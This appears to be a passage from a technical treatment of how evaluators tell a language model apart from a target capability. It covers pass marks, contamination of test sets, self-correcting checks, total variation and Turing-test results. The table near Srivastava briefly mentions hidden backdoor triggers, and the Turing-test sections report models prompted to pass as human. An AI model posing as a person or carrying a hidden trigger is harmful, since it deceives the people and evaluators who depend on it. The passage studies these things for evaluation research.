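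Suppose the model answers each question correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the capability always answers correctly. If the evaluator asks 100 questions and accepts only if all the answers are right, it accepts the model with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. It always accepts the capability, so its distinction is about 0.63. If it instead accepts when at least 95 answers are right, it rejects the model in only about one run in 2,000, and its distinction is about 0.0005. At ε = 0.05, the model therefore fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

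The table gives the distinction for several pass marks and for models of three levels of accuracy.

| Right answers needed out of 100 | Model 99% accurate | Model 95% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 98 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.94 |

With a pass mark of 95, a tester will nearly always reject a model that is 90 per cent accurate but rarely reject one that is 99 per cent accurate. To distinguish 99 per cent accuracy from perfection, the tester needs a higher pass mark or more questions.

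The strictest rule has the largest distinction here because the reference never fails. It does less well when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge rejects 2 per cent of correct answers at random and never accepts a wrong one. The capability then has all 100 answers accepted in only 13 per cent of runs, and the 99-per-cent model in 5 per cent, so the strictest rule's distinction falls from 0.63 to 0.08. With a pass mark of 98, the evaluator accepts the capability in 68 per cent of runs and the model in 42 per cent, which gives a distinction of 0.25, the largest for any pass mark in this case.

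Without a reference arm, a tester who assumed the capability always passes would report 0.95 for the strictest rule, mostly because of the judge's errors.

Naming the evaluator in a claim therefore means stating its verdict rule as well as its questions.

### Questions the model may have trained on

Everything so far assumes that the model hasn't already learnt the answers to the test. That is hard to guarantee for language models that train on much of the internet, because test questions can get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. A test set may be online, or its author may have taken the questions from a source that is. Questions can also leak when a tester sends them to a company's model and the company later trains on them.

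Defences against leaked test questions include encrypting test files, adding marker strings that make copies easy to find, and using a program to generate new questions. Developers also search their training data for passages that overlap with the test, but simple searches miss reworded questions.

A model that has memorised the answer key has a distinction of zero for an evaluator that uses that key, but most people want to know the model's distinction for an evaluator that draws new questions from p(x).

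Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when an evaluator can estimate a model's error rate on new questions using only questions its trainer already had. Lauren trains the model and Evelyn evaluates it. Both have the same sample of questions with correct answers, drawn from p(x). Lauren may use the sample however she likes and produce any model. Evelyn sees the model's answers to the sample and has to estimate its error rate on new questions from p(x). If each question has one right answer, this error rate is the distinction of an evaluator that asks one new question.

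#### When old questions are enough

Talwar's answer depends on whether a small number of inputs account for most of the use. For each number t, he considers the set of at most t inputs that leaves out the least probability. He calls the distribution amenable if the probability left out can be made as small as one likes by taking t large enough. Any distribution over a finite list of questions is amenable, so in practice the number of inputs needed matters more than whether the condition holds.

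In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, for example, 1,000 different words account for nearly three quarters of all occurrences, and 10,000 account for nearly 93 per cent. Talwar suggests that a moderate number of words could therefore be enough to test a program that reads English aloud.

Another of his examples is a transit agency's chatbot. Many passengers will ask how much a monthly pass costs, and the question may appear many times in the model's training data. If the chatbot has memorised the right answer, passengers still get it. Removing the question from the test to avoid contamination would leave out something the chatbot has to do every day.

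Suppose 200 questions make up 95 per cent of what passengers ask. The tester asks the chatbot all 200, and the ones it gets wrong make up 3 per cent of the traffic. Its overall error rate is 3 per cent if it answers everything else correctly and 8 per cent if it gets everything else wrong. The distinction is therefore between 0.03 and 0.08, whatever the chatbot was trained on. The chatbot passes at ε = 0.10 and fails at ε = 0.02. At ε = 0.05 the tester can't tell from these 200 questions whether it passes.

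Evelyn's procedure follows the same reasoning. She splits her sample in two and records the model's answers to the questions in the first part. She uses the second part to estimate how often each question occurs, and counts any question that wasn't in the first part as an error. She doesn't need to know in advance that the distribution is concentrated. Talwar gives a version that estimates the concentration from the sample and returns upper and lower limits on the error rate. If use is spread widely across questions, the limits are still valid but too far apart to be useful.

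An evaluator needs far more old questions than new ones to estimate a model's error rate. If 1,000 yes-or-no questions cover all use, then by Talwar's formula, an estimate to within 0.15 with 90 per cent confidence requires about 756,000 entries from a log of real questions, most of them repeats. Fewer than 70 new questions would be enough. His formula doesn't give the exact minimum, but he proves that, in the worst case, the number of entries must grow in proportion to the number of common questions. A model that makes its errors on questions that are more common in use than their counts in the sample suggest is harder to deal with than one that has merely memorised the sample.

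#### When they are not

No method based only on the old questions can reliably estimate the error rate if use is spread over too many inputs. Suppose the capability is multiplying two five-digit numbers, all 8.1 billion ordered pairs are equally likely, and Evelyn has 1,000 old problems. A model that always multiplies correctly gives the same answers to these problems as one that has memorised the 1,000 answers and gets everything else wrong. Evelyn must therefore give both models the same estimate, although their error rates are zero and almost 1. Her estimate is off by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

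Talwar proves that this problem affects every distribution that isn't concentrated. If k old questions are always enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.05 on average, then some set of k inputs must cover at least 90 per cent of use. This holds however the evaluator scores the answers.

Talwar's proof allows Lauren to produce the worst possible model, which a real developer is unlikely to do on purpose. He leaves open whether a reasonable restriction on her that Evelyn could check would make the task easier. He also cites a study of image classifiers that scored noticeably lower on new images than on the old benchmark but stayed in almost the same order. An old test may therefore still show which of two models is better, but it can't reliably show whether a distinction is below ε, because that depends on the actual error rate.

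#### What extra queries can add

Evelyn can do better if she can ask the model about inputs outside the old sample. If she has correct answers to the new questions, she can measure the model's error rate. Talwar also shows that a self-corrector sometimes lets her use new questions whose answers nobody knows.

A self-corrector works out the answer that the model's general behaviour implies for a given input by combining the model's answers to other inputs, instead of relying on its direct answer. This is possible only if the capability belongs to a known family of rules whose answers on different inputs are related.

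Parity is the simplest family. Each input is a string of bits, and the rule has a secret list of positions. The correct answer is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 if the number is even. For any two strings x and r, let x ⊕ r be the string with a 1 wherever x and r differ. Every parity rule c then satisfies

c(x) = c(x ⊕ r) ⊕ c(r),

where ⊕ between two answers gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. To check the model on an old question x, Evelyn picks a random string r, asks the model about r and about x ⊕ r, and combines the two answers. Each of the two strings is random when taken alone, so if the strings are long, the model is very unlikely to have memorised the answer to either.

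An example with four-bit strings shows how this catches a model that has memorised the test. The true rule uses positions 1 and 2. The old test contains 1100, which has two 1s in those positions, so the correct answer is 0. The model has memorised this answer, so asking it about 1100 directly would reveal nothing, but everywhere else it follows a different rule that uses positions 1 and 3. Evelyn picks r = 0111, which makes x ⊕ r = 1011. The model answers 1 for 0111 and 0 for 1011. These answers differ, so the corrected answer for 1100 is 1, which contradicts the key.

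If the model sometimes departs from its general rule, one pair of queries can give a wrong answer. Suppose it does so on 5 per cent of random strings. The corrected answer from one pair is then wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, and the majority result from five random choices of r is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

Comparing corrected answers with the key shows whether the model's general rule is the right one. To measure how often the model departs from that rule, Evelyn must also compare its direct and corrected answers on new strings. Together the two comparisons give an upper limit on the error rate without anyone having to know the correct answers for the new strings. She needs enough old questions to identify the true rule, roughly as many as there are bits in a string.

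It isn't enough to check that the model gets the old questions right and nearly always follows some parity rule. If the strings in the example were longer, the model would pass both checks and still be wrong on half of all new inputs.

The query rule of a self-corrector needn't be adaptive, because Evelyn can choose every r before the run. She is protected because the strings are new to the model. Arithmetic has similar relations, such as 37 × 48 = 37 × 50 − 37 × 2. Talwar compares this to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions, which has lowered the scores of several models. A model that has learnt the answer should still choose it when the answer moves from B to D.

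Shuffling the answer options catches a model that has memorised the letter of the correct answer, but not one that has memorised its text. The right dose of one drug can't be calculated from the right doses of others, so a tester who wants to check rare pharmacy questions has to write new ones and pay a pharmacist to answer them.

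## Measuring the advantage and converting between its definitions

The same evaluator can score 0.10 on one scale and 0.20 on another, so a figure for its success means little until the reader knows the scale. The distinction is a gap between two acceptance rates. Cryptographers often use a guessing game instead, in which a fair coin decides whether the box holds the model or the real capability, and the evaluator says which it is. A blind guess is right half the time, so the guessing advantage is

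|Pr[the guess is correct] − ½|.

### From correct guesses to the distinction

An evaluator can play this game by naming the capability when it accepts and the model when it rejects. When the box holds the capability, the guess is right with probability Pr[e accepts μ]. When it holds the model, the guess is right with probability 1 − Pr[e accepts g]. Each case comes up half the time, so

Pr[correct] = ½ Pr[e accepts μ] + ½ (1 − Pr[e accepts g])
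= ½ + ½ (Pr[e accepts μ] − Pr[e accepts g]).

The guessing advantage is half the distinction. An evaluator that guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time has a guessing advantage of 0.10 and a distinction of 0.20. One that is always right has a guessing advantage of 0.50 and a distinction of 1.

This conversion assumes that a fair coin chooses between the two cases. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) cites an online game in which players chatted briefly with a person or a language model and said which it was. They were right 73 per cent of the time with a person, 60 per cent with a bot, and 68 per cent overall. They therefore answered "person" in 73 per cent of games with a person and 40 per cent of games with a bot, a distinction of 0.33. Doubling the overall accuracy's excess over one half gives 0.36 instead, because the partners were not evenly split. For the overall accuracy to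 be 68 per cent, roughly 60 per cent of them must have been people. A player who always answered "person" would have been right in roughly 60 per cent of those games, with a distinction of zero. Adding the two separate accuracies and subtracting 1 gives the correct distinction whatever the mix: 0.73 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.33.

A single rate near 50 per cent can also mislead when it is an acceptance rate, because it looks like chance accuracy. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), participants talked for five minutes with one hidden partner and judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. They judged real people to be human more often than that, so the distinction was above zero.

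### What epsilon stands for

Authors also use ε for different quantities. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, uses it to limit the guessing advantage. A model that only just passes at Hasan's ε = 0.10 therefore has a distinction of 0.20 and fails at ε = 0.10 under the 2023 definition. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, compare a language model's output with its training text, and their ε limits a difference in acceptance rates averaged over many passages of text.

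| Work | What ε measures or limits | Value when a fair-coin guesser is right 60 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | Distinction | 0.20 |
| Cao and Vempala | Difference in acceptance rates, averaged over real text | 0.20 |
| Hasan | Guessing advantage | 0.10 |
| Mitropolsky | Excess of the success rate over one half | 0.10 |
| Srivastava | Frequency of a hidden trigger among test queries | No conversion |

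Srivastava writes ε_R for the error in a risk estimate and δ for how often the trigger occurs once the model is in use. Murty and colleagues use δ for the allowed failure probability in training. Because notation varies between papers, a threshold copied from one paper into another protocol should come with its definition.

### The best evaluator in a class

A claim about a class of evaluators concerns the supremum of their distinctions, which is the smallest number that none of the distinctions exceeds. The supremum is used instead of the maximum because the distinctions in an infinite class may approach a limit that none of them reaches. For the model that always returns "large", the evaluator with the stored word had a distinction of zero and the one that asks twice had 0.5. The supremum for a class containing just these two is 0.5, so the model passes against the class only if ε is at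 least 0.5.

Testers can seldom try every member of a class. Hasan trains several programs to tell two models apart and reports the highest advantage among them. Apart from sampling error, this figure can only understate the supremum over the class, because an untried member might do better.

When the class contains every possible evaluator of the same data, the supremum is the total variation distance. Suppose the evaluator sees one response to a fixed query, and let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities that the capability and the model give the response y. Then

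TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all responses y.

For example, let a question have three possible responses:

| Response | Capability | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the total variation distance is half that, 0.20. This is the largest advantage an evaluator can have, and it achieves it by accepting A and B, the responses that the capability gives more often than the model. It then accepts the capability's responses 80 per cent of the time and the model's 60 per cent. Accepting C as well, or rejecting A or B, would narrow the gap. If a fair coin decides whether a response comes from the capability or the model, the best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + 0.20)/2, or 60 per cent.

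Total variation is also the lowest rate at which two systems' responses can disagree when they are generated in pairs and each system keeps its own probabilities. The capability and the model share a probability of 0.40 on A, 0.20 on B and 0.20 on C, for a total of 0.80. The best pairing therefore makes their responses agree 80 per cent of the time, so the total variation is 0.20.

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance exactly, because that would mean adding up differences over every possible page of text, but a developer can sometimes calculate an upper bound from the model's training loss. The usual loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. The model's average excess loss over a perfect predictor is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root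 of half this divergence. A divergence of 0.02 (in natural logarithms) gives an upper bound of 0.10, and halving that bound requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

Cao and Vempala apply this to evaluators that examine k tokens at a time in documents n tokens long. If D is the divergence over whole documents, no such evaluator has an average advantage above √(kD/2n). With k = 10, n = 1,000 and D = 1, the limit is about 0.07. A developer who knows only the model's loss can't calculate this limit, because D is the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid.

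### Judges who see both systems

In a side-by-side test, the judge sees the model and the capability together and says which is which. A fair coin decides their positions, so blind guessing again succeeds half the time. Doubling the guessing advantage no longer gives the distinction, because the judge has two sets of responses.

Suppose 10 per cent of pharmacists' responses contain an abbreviation the model never uses, 10 per cent of the model's responses contain an em dash the pharmacists never use, and the remaining responses are alike. The total variation distance between the two response distributions is 0.10, so a judge who sees one response can be right at most 55 per cent of the time. A judge who sees one response from each system finds at least one of these clues in 19 per cent of pairs and can guess at random on the rest, which gives an accuracy of 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5, or 59.5 per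 cent. The guessing advantage is then 0.095, and doubling it would give a total variation distance of 0.19 instead of the correct 0.10.

What a side-by-side advantage of *a* does prove is that the two response distributions differ by at least *a* in total variation. To see why, call the positions left and right and compare how often the judge picks the left-hand system as the capability in three arrangements:

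- p₁, with the capability on the left and the model on the right
- p₀, with a copy of the model on each side
- p₂, with the model on the left and the capability on the right

The judge is right with probability ½ p₁ + ½ (1 − p₂), so if it beats chance by *a*, then p₁ − p₂ = 2a. This difference is the sum of p₁ − p₀ and p₀ − p₂, so at least one of those terms must be *a* or more. Each term compares two arrangements that differ only on one side, which holds the capability in one arrangement and the model in the other. The judge and the spare copy of the model therefore form an ordinary evaluator of one hidden system, with a distinction of at least *a*.

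An ideal judge is at least as accurate in a side-by-side test as in a single-system test. It can apply its rule for single responses to both sides and toss a coin when the two verdicts are the same, which gives the same accuracy as the single-system test.

Some testers discard part of the data. Hasan's judge model had an advantage of 0.081 when it compared a trained student model with its teacher, but Hasan filtered out pairs on which the judge's choice changed when the responses swapped places. The judge is right about each discarded pair in one order and wrong in the other, so including these pairs would pull the advantage towards zero.

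### A model that wins too often

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran side-by-side tests in which a human interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators took it for the person in 73 per cent of its games.

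Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 27 per cent of games, which is usually read as a clear pass. A tester who reversed every verdict would be right in 73 per cent, and the advantage is the same in both cases, |0.27 − 0.50| = 0.23. The interrogators' verdicts on ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that served as a control, were right 77 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.27. The verdicts therefore carried nearly as much information about which witness was GPT-4.5 as about which was ELIZA.

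The definition of distinction uses the absolute value of the advantage, so a negative advantage counts too. Cao and Vempala justify this by noting that if an evaluator's advantage is negative, the evaluator with the opposite outputs has a positive one. But reversing the verdicts requires knowing that they are usually wrong. The interrogators couldn't have known this because they got no feedback after each game, whereas the researchers could see it in the results.

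Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. They acknowledge that a rate well above 50 per cent might suggest failure at a test of indistinguishability, but reply that some people also seem more human than others and would beat them. That variation can't explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent win rate. If randomly chosen people had taken the model's place, they would have won half the games on average, however much people differ. Jones and Bergen's stronger suggestion is that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. In that case the target capability would be playing such a part, and the test would need a reference arm of people given the same instructions.

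A later test used 15-minute conversations and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games. This is a two-sided advantage of 0.09, because reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have made them right 59 per cent of the time. By this measure GPT-5 was a closer imitation than GPT-4.5, although it won less often. The model may not be the only reason for the difference, since the conversations were longer and the participants were different.

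A rate near 50 per cent can also hide errors that cancel out. Given the same instructions as GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 won 56 per cent of its five-minute games overall, but 45 per cent against the undergraduates and 65 per cent against the people recruited online. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, found a clearer case in 36 games played in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They report an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number incorrect, divided by all verdicts. The final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, a ratio of 0.03. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, this ratio is twice the signed guessing advantage, and about 51 per cent of the verdicts were correct.

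The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, 178 in all, with an overall ratio of −0.02. Sorted by reason, these verdicts look less like guesses:

| Main basis for the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language and style | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known features of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
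| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but of the 23 verdicts that cited it, 2 were correct and 15 incorrect. Reversing only the 58 verdicts based on language would raise the overall ratio from −0.02 to about 0.20, which is 60 per cent correct. This reversal rule was derived from the same games, so a tester would have to try it on new ones before relying on it. The result still shows how a panel can score close to chance even when its members' answers contain usable evidence.

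### When only one direction matters

Some claims are about being at least as good as the reference. A tester can then drop the absolute value and require

Pr[e accepts μ] − Pr[e accepts g] ≤ ε.

Under this one-sided rule, a model that does arithmetic better than ordinary adults passes. So does a model that gives safe doses more often than pharmacists do, and a hospital would have no reason to reject it for being better than they are.

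The one-sided rule makes sense only if acceptance means something better than rejection, such as "every dose was safe". For an evaluator that accepts responses without em dashes, neither verdict is better. The one-sided rule is also equivalent to the two-sided rule when it is required for a whole class in which every evaluator has a counterpart that asks the same questions and gives the opposite verdict. Anyone making a one-sided claim therefore has to state in advance what acceptance means and exclude the reversed evaluators.

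Mitropolsky's comparison of two agents is one-sided because it limits only how often the examining agent is right. The other agent still qualifies if the examiner is wrong most of the time. For the Turing tests, the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided measure depends on how the result will be used. Someone worried about fraud wants to know how often people take the model for a person, so 73 per cent is worse than 50. If the model stands in for people in a survey, a difference in either direction is a fault.

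### How the distinction grows with more queries

A small difference on each query can become a large one over a long test. Suppose that on every possible query, the model's response distribution and the capability's differ by at most t in total variation. Then an evaluator that sends r queries, even adaptive ones, has a distinction of at most

1 − (1 − t)^r,

which is itself at most rt.

For the proof, we run the evaluator twice in parallel, once on the capability and once on the model, with the same random choices in both runs. The first query is then the same in both, and we can pair the responses so that they agree with probability at least 1 − t. If they agree, the evaluator sends the same second query in both runs, and the responses can again agree with probability at least 1 − t. All r responses therefore agree with probability at least (1 − t)^r, and when they do, the two verdicts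 are identical. The acceptance rates thus differ by at most 1 − (1 − t)^r.

Srivastava proves this bound for independent samples. The bound extends to adaptive queries because the evaluator bases its next query on a record that is still the same in both runs. In a conversation, the query includes everything said so far, so the limit t has to hold for every possible history.

| Queries | Ceiling for t = 0.001 | Ceiling for t = 0.01 |
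|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | above 0.999 |

For t = 0.001 and 100 queries, the simpler limit rt gives 0.10 instead of 0.095. This limit is useful for planning. For example, keeping t at or below 0.0005 guarantees a distinction of at most 0.05 over 100 queries. The same calculation applies to users who keep querying a model after its release.

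Some evaluators reach the ceiling. The one that requires 100 right answers out of 100 does so when the model is 99 per cent accurate and the capability is perfect, a difference of 0.01 per question, because a single wrong answer proves that the box doesn't hold the perfect capability. Other differences build up far more slowly. Suppose the capability answers A half the time, the model answers A 51 per cent of the time, and both choose afresh for each query. The difference per query is again 0.01, but the best evaluator with 100 queries has a distinction of only about 0.08. Its best method is to count the As, but the count varies by about five from run to run, which largely hides the expected difference of one.

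### A small average difference is not enough

The growth bound holds only if the limit t applies to every query the evaluator might send. Limiting the average difference over typical queries gives the same bound only against an evaluator that draws its queries independently from that distribution. Suppose a model is always wrong on one query in 1,000 and perfect on the rest. Its average difference from the capability is 0.001, and an evaluator with 100 random queries has a distinction of at most 0.095. An evaluator that knows one of the bad queries can send it and reach a distinction of 1 in one round.

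An evaluator may also find the bad query during the test, as the adaptive one did with the newest entry in the catalogue.

An average limits how common large differences can be. If the average difference is 0.001, queries with a difference of 0.1 or more can make up at most 1 per cent of use, because otherwise they alone would push the average above 0.001. But the average doesn't show which queries they are or who will send them. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. The average looks good, but a driver in a snowy region meets these barely tested conditions on nearly every trip.

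Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the ordinary training loss, with a suitable choice of model size, produces a language model that no evaluator below a given size can distinguish from the training text by looking at k tokens at a time. The evaluator's advantage is averaged over all positions in a document, and the text before each position comes from real documents, so the theorem guarantees little about how the model responds to an unusual prompt.

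They give a suitable prompt: "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". If factoring large numbers is intractable, as is commonly assumed, models that produce text one token at a time will fail on such prompts once the number is large enough. An evaluator can multiply two large primes, ask for the factors and check the response with one multiplication. It would almost always reject the model and never reject a capability that by definition gives the right factors. Ordinary documents contain so few prompts like this that the failures hardly affect the average.

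### Comparing through a third system

For a fixed evaluator, distinctions obey the triangle inequality. If h is any third system, then

dist_e(g, μ) ≤ dist_e(g, h) + dist_e(h, μ).

Each system has one acceptance rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the distance between any two of these rates is never more than the sum of their distances from a third.

This can save expensive runs in the reference arm. Suppose a tester has compared a model with pharmacists and measured a distinction of 0.04. The developer then releases a new version, and the same evaluator's distinction between the old and new versions is 0.03. The new version's distinction from the pharmacists is then between 0.01 and 0.07, because the update changed the model's acceptance rate by only 0.03. At ε = 0.10 the new version passes without any more answers from pharmacists, but at ε = 0.05 the tester needs more runs. Small changes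 can also add up. After ten updates, each with a distinction of 0.01 from the version before, the distinction between the original and the last version could be 0.10.

Knowing the signs of the differences can make the result exact. In the test by Jones and colleagues, participants judged ELIZA to be human 22 per cent of the time, GPT-4 54 per cent, and real people more often than either. Because the rate for real people was the highest, ELIZA's distinction from them was exactly 0.32 larger than GPT-4's, regardless of how much higher that rate was.

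The inequality also holds for the supremum over a fixed class of evaluators, and so for total variation. It can fail if the evaluator changes between comparisons. For example, the stored-word evaluator has a distinction of zero between the model that always outputs "large" and the capability, and the evaluator that asks twice has a distinction of zero between the capability and an exact copy of it. The inequality would then give a distinction of zero between the model and the copy, but the evaluator that asks twice has a distinction of 0.5 between them.

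Mitropolsky's ordering of agents runs into this difficulty. If A is at least as intelligent as B, and B is at least as intelligent as C, it does not automatically follow that A is at least as intelligent as C. B is the examiner in the first comparison and C in the second, so C may notice differences between A and B that B missed. Mitropolsky gives an informal proof that the conclusion does hold for a modified test, in which the examiner can consult a separate copy of itself, but only for agents that meet two conditions. As examiners, they must sometimes ask their partner to imitate another agent. When asked to imitate one themselves, they must respond in the same way whatever came earlier in the conversation.

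## Deciding how strong the evaluator must be compared with the model

A pass is informative only if the evaluator would have failed a worse model. An evaluator that always accepts has a distinction of zero for every model, so even at ε = 0 it would pass a program that gave the same one-word answer to every question on a pharmacy test.

Real evaluators can come close to this extreme. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) ran 2,160 imitation games among nine language models in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. In each game, a model questioned a hidden partner and decided whether the partner was a copy of the same model or a different model imitating it.

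| Evaluator | Accepted a copy of itself | Imitator | Accepted the imitator | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 23 of 25 | Ministral 8B | 24 of 25 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 38 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | Ministral 8B | 0 of 25 | 0.98 |

Ministral 8B had the lowest overall score of the nine, yet Qwen3 wrongly accepted it almost every time and Claude never did. Qwen3's distinction is small because it accepts nearly everything. GPT-5.4 has the opposite fault. It rejected most copies of itself, so its distinction was only 0.13 even though it rejected Gemini 36 times in 38.

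### Running the evaluator on damaged models

Before the real test, a tester can check that the evaluator rejects systems with known faults. The cleanest way to make such a system is to add errors to the reference. For example, the tester can put a pharmacist in the box and have a program change the dose in a fixed share of the replies. The altered system still writes exactly as a pharmacist does, so the evaluator can reject it only for the wrong doses. If the tester used a weak language model instead, the evaluator might reject it for its style, which wouldn't show that the evaluator can detect a wrong dose.

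The amount of damage matters too. Take an evaluator that asks 20 questions about doses and accepts if at least 18 answers are right. Assume the undamaged pharmacist is always right.

| Share of doses changed | Damaged system accepted | Distinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.79 |

At ε = 0.10, a system can pass even if it gets one dose in 20 wrong. If a hospital finds that error rate unacceptable, this evaluator is too weak for the hospital's purposes, and the tester can tell this before testing any model. Requiring all 20 answers to be right raises the distinction at that error rate to 0.64.

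The tester needs a damaged system for each kind of fault that the claim rules out. If the claim covers conversations, one damaged system should forget an allergy that the patient mentioned three turns earlier. An evaluator that asks 20 unrelated questions can't detect this fault, so it accepts the system as often as it accepts a pharmacist. The tester also has to include the undamaged reference in the check, because otherwise an evaluator that rejects everything would pass.

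### The definition of pseudointelligence

Murty and colleagues also define what it means for a way of training models to hold up against a way of training evaluators. Their definition has these parts:

- a class of capabilities, M
- a model learner, which receives m(ε, δ) independent samples of a capability μ and outputs a model g from a stated class
- an evaluator learner, which receives n(ε, δ) separate samples of the same capability and outputs an evaluator e from another stated class

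The model learner is pseudointelligent with respect to the evaluator learner and M if, for every μ in M and every ε and δ between 0 and 1,

Pr[dist_e(g, μ) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

This probability covers the random choice of samples and any randomness in the two learners. The number of samples on each side and the number of rounds may depend on ε and δ. The definition applies to the learner instead of the model because Murty and colleagues regard intelligence as an ability to learn various capabilities, not just have one.

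ε is the largest distinction allowed, and δ is the largest share of training runs that may exceed it. A learner might produce a flawless model in 97 per cent of runs and one with a distinction of 0.8 in the other 3 per cent. It meets the condition at δ = 0.05 for every ε, but at δ = 0.01 it fails for every ε below 0.8. Another learner, whose models always have a distinction of 0.06, meets the condition at ε = 0.10 for every δ and fails at ε = 0.05 for every δ. Pseudointelligence requires the condition to hold for every ε and δ, so neither learner qualifies unless more samples would improve its models.

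Someone who buys one finished model can measure its distinction but can't check δ, because that would take repeated training on fresh samples.

The definition limits the distinction of the evaluator that training produces, whereas ε-pseudorandomness requires a small gap for every distinguisher in a class. Suppose a class contains 1,000 evaluators, of which one has a distinction of 1 for the model and the rest have zero. If the evaluator learner outputs that one in 1 per cent of attempts, the definition's condition holds at δ = 0.01 for every ε, but the model is not ε-pseudorandom against the class for any ε below 1.

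The definition sets no minimum strength for the evaluator learner. If the evaluator learner ignores its samples and always outputs an evaluator that accepts everything, every model learner is pseudointelligent, including one that learns nothing. The label is therefore only as informative as the accompanying description of the evaluator learner.

### Four resources to compare

Murty and colleagues argue that when developers put more resources into a model, testers should put more into evaluating it. They list several resources to compare.

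| Resource | On the model's side | On the evaluator's side |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Examples of the capability for training the model | Separate examples for building the evaluator |
| Expressiveness | How many different models training could produce | How many different evaluators training could produce |
| Training compute | Work spent on finding a good model | Work spent on finding a good evaluator |
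| Running cost | Work needed to compute one response | Work needed to choose each query and reach a verdict |

A class's expressiveness determines whether it contains an evaluator that would expose the model, and training compute affects whether anyone finds that evaluator. In the catalogue of a million entries with one wrong description at a random position, a class with one evaluator for each entry contains an evaluator with a distinction of 1. But a tester who has no clue where the error is may have to try hundreds of thousands of evaluators to find the right one.

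A simple measure of a class's expressiveness is the number of bits needed to specify one member. Choosing 20 questions from a bank of 1,000 takes about 138 bits, while specifying a model with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion. Yet 20 well-chosen questions can expose a bad model, even though the evaluator is far weaker by this measure. Learning theory has better measures for classes of models. Murty and colleagues, who call the bit count naive, say that researchers still need to develop equivalents for classes of evaluators.

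The evaluator can sometimes use far less computation than the model, because checking an answer may be much easier than finding it. Besides factoring, Cao and Vempala give the example of logical formulas. Finding values of the variables that make a long formula true can be extremely hard, but checking proposed values only requires substituting them into the formula. For other capabilities, checking is about as hard as finding the answer. Judging whether a dose suits a patient with four other prescriptions, for example, takes about as much knowledge as choosing the dose.

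Murty and colleagues prove no bounds on these resources. In particular, they leave open how the evaluator's number of samples, n, must grow with the model's, m, so a tester can't use their definition to work out how many examples are enough.

### A model as its own evaluator

The easiest way to get an evaluator with a model's knowledge is to use the model itself. Murty and colleagues describe how to turn a model that answers yes-no questions into an evaluator. The evaluator draws a question, sends it into the box, and accepts if the response matches the model's own answer.

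If the model always repeats its answers, this evaluator accepts it in every run, whether its accuracy is 90 per cent or 60. The model's errors show up only in the reference arm, where the real capability gives the right answer. That answer agrees with a 90-per-cent-accurate model's answer 90 per cent of the time, so the distinction is |1.00 − 0.90| = 0.10, the model's true error rate. But the reference arm requires the right answers, and a tester who has them could mark the model's answers directly.

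For self-evaluation to fit the definition, the evaluator must come from a separate training run on independent samples. Murty and colleagues argue that an evaluator derived from the finished model, which is the usual practice, can't support a claim of intelligence, though it may be useful for other purposes, such as helping human evaluators.

Separate training doesn't remove the problem if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose the evaluator is a second model that is also 90 per cent accurate. On a yes-no question, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If both are wrong on 5 per cent of questions, each is wrong alone on another 5 per cent, so they disagree on 10 per cent and agree on 90 per cent.

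| Questions that both models get wrong | Evaluator accepts the first model | Evaluator accepts the capability | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10% (identical errors) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

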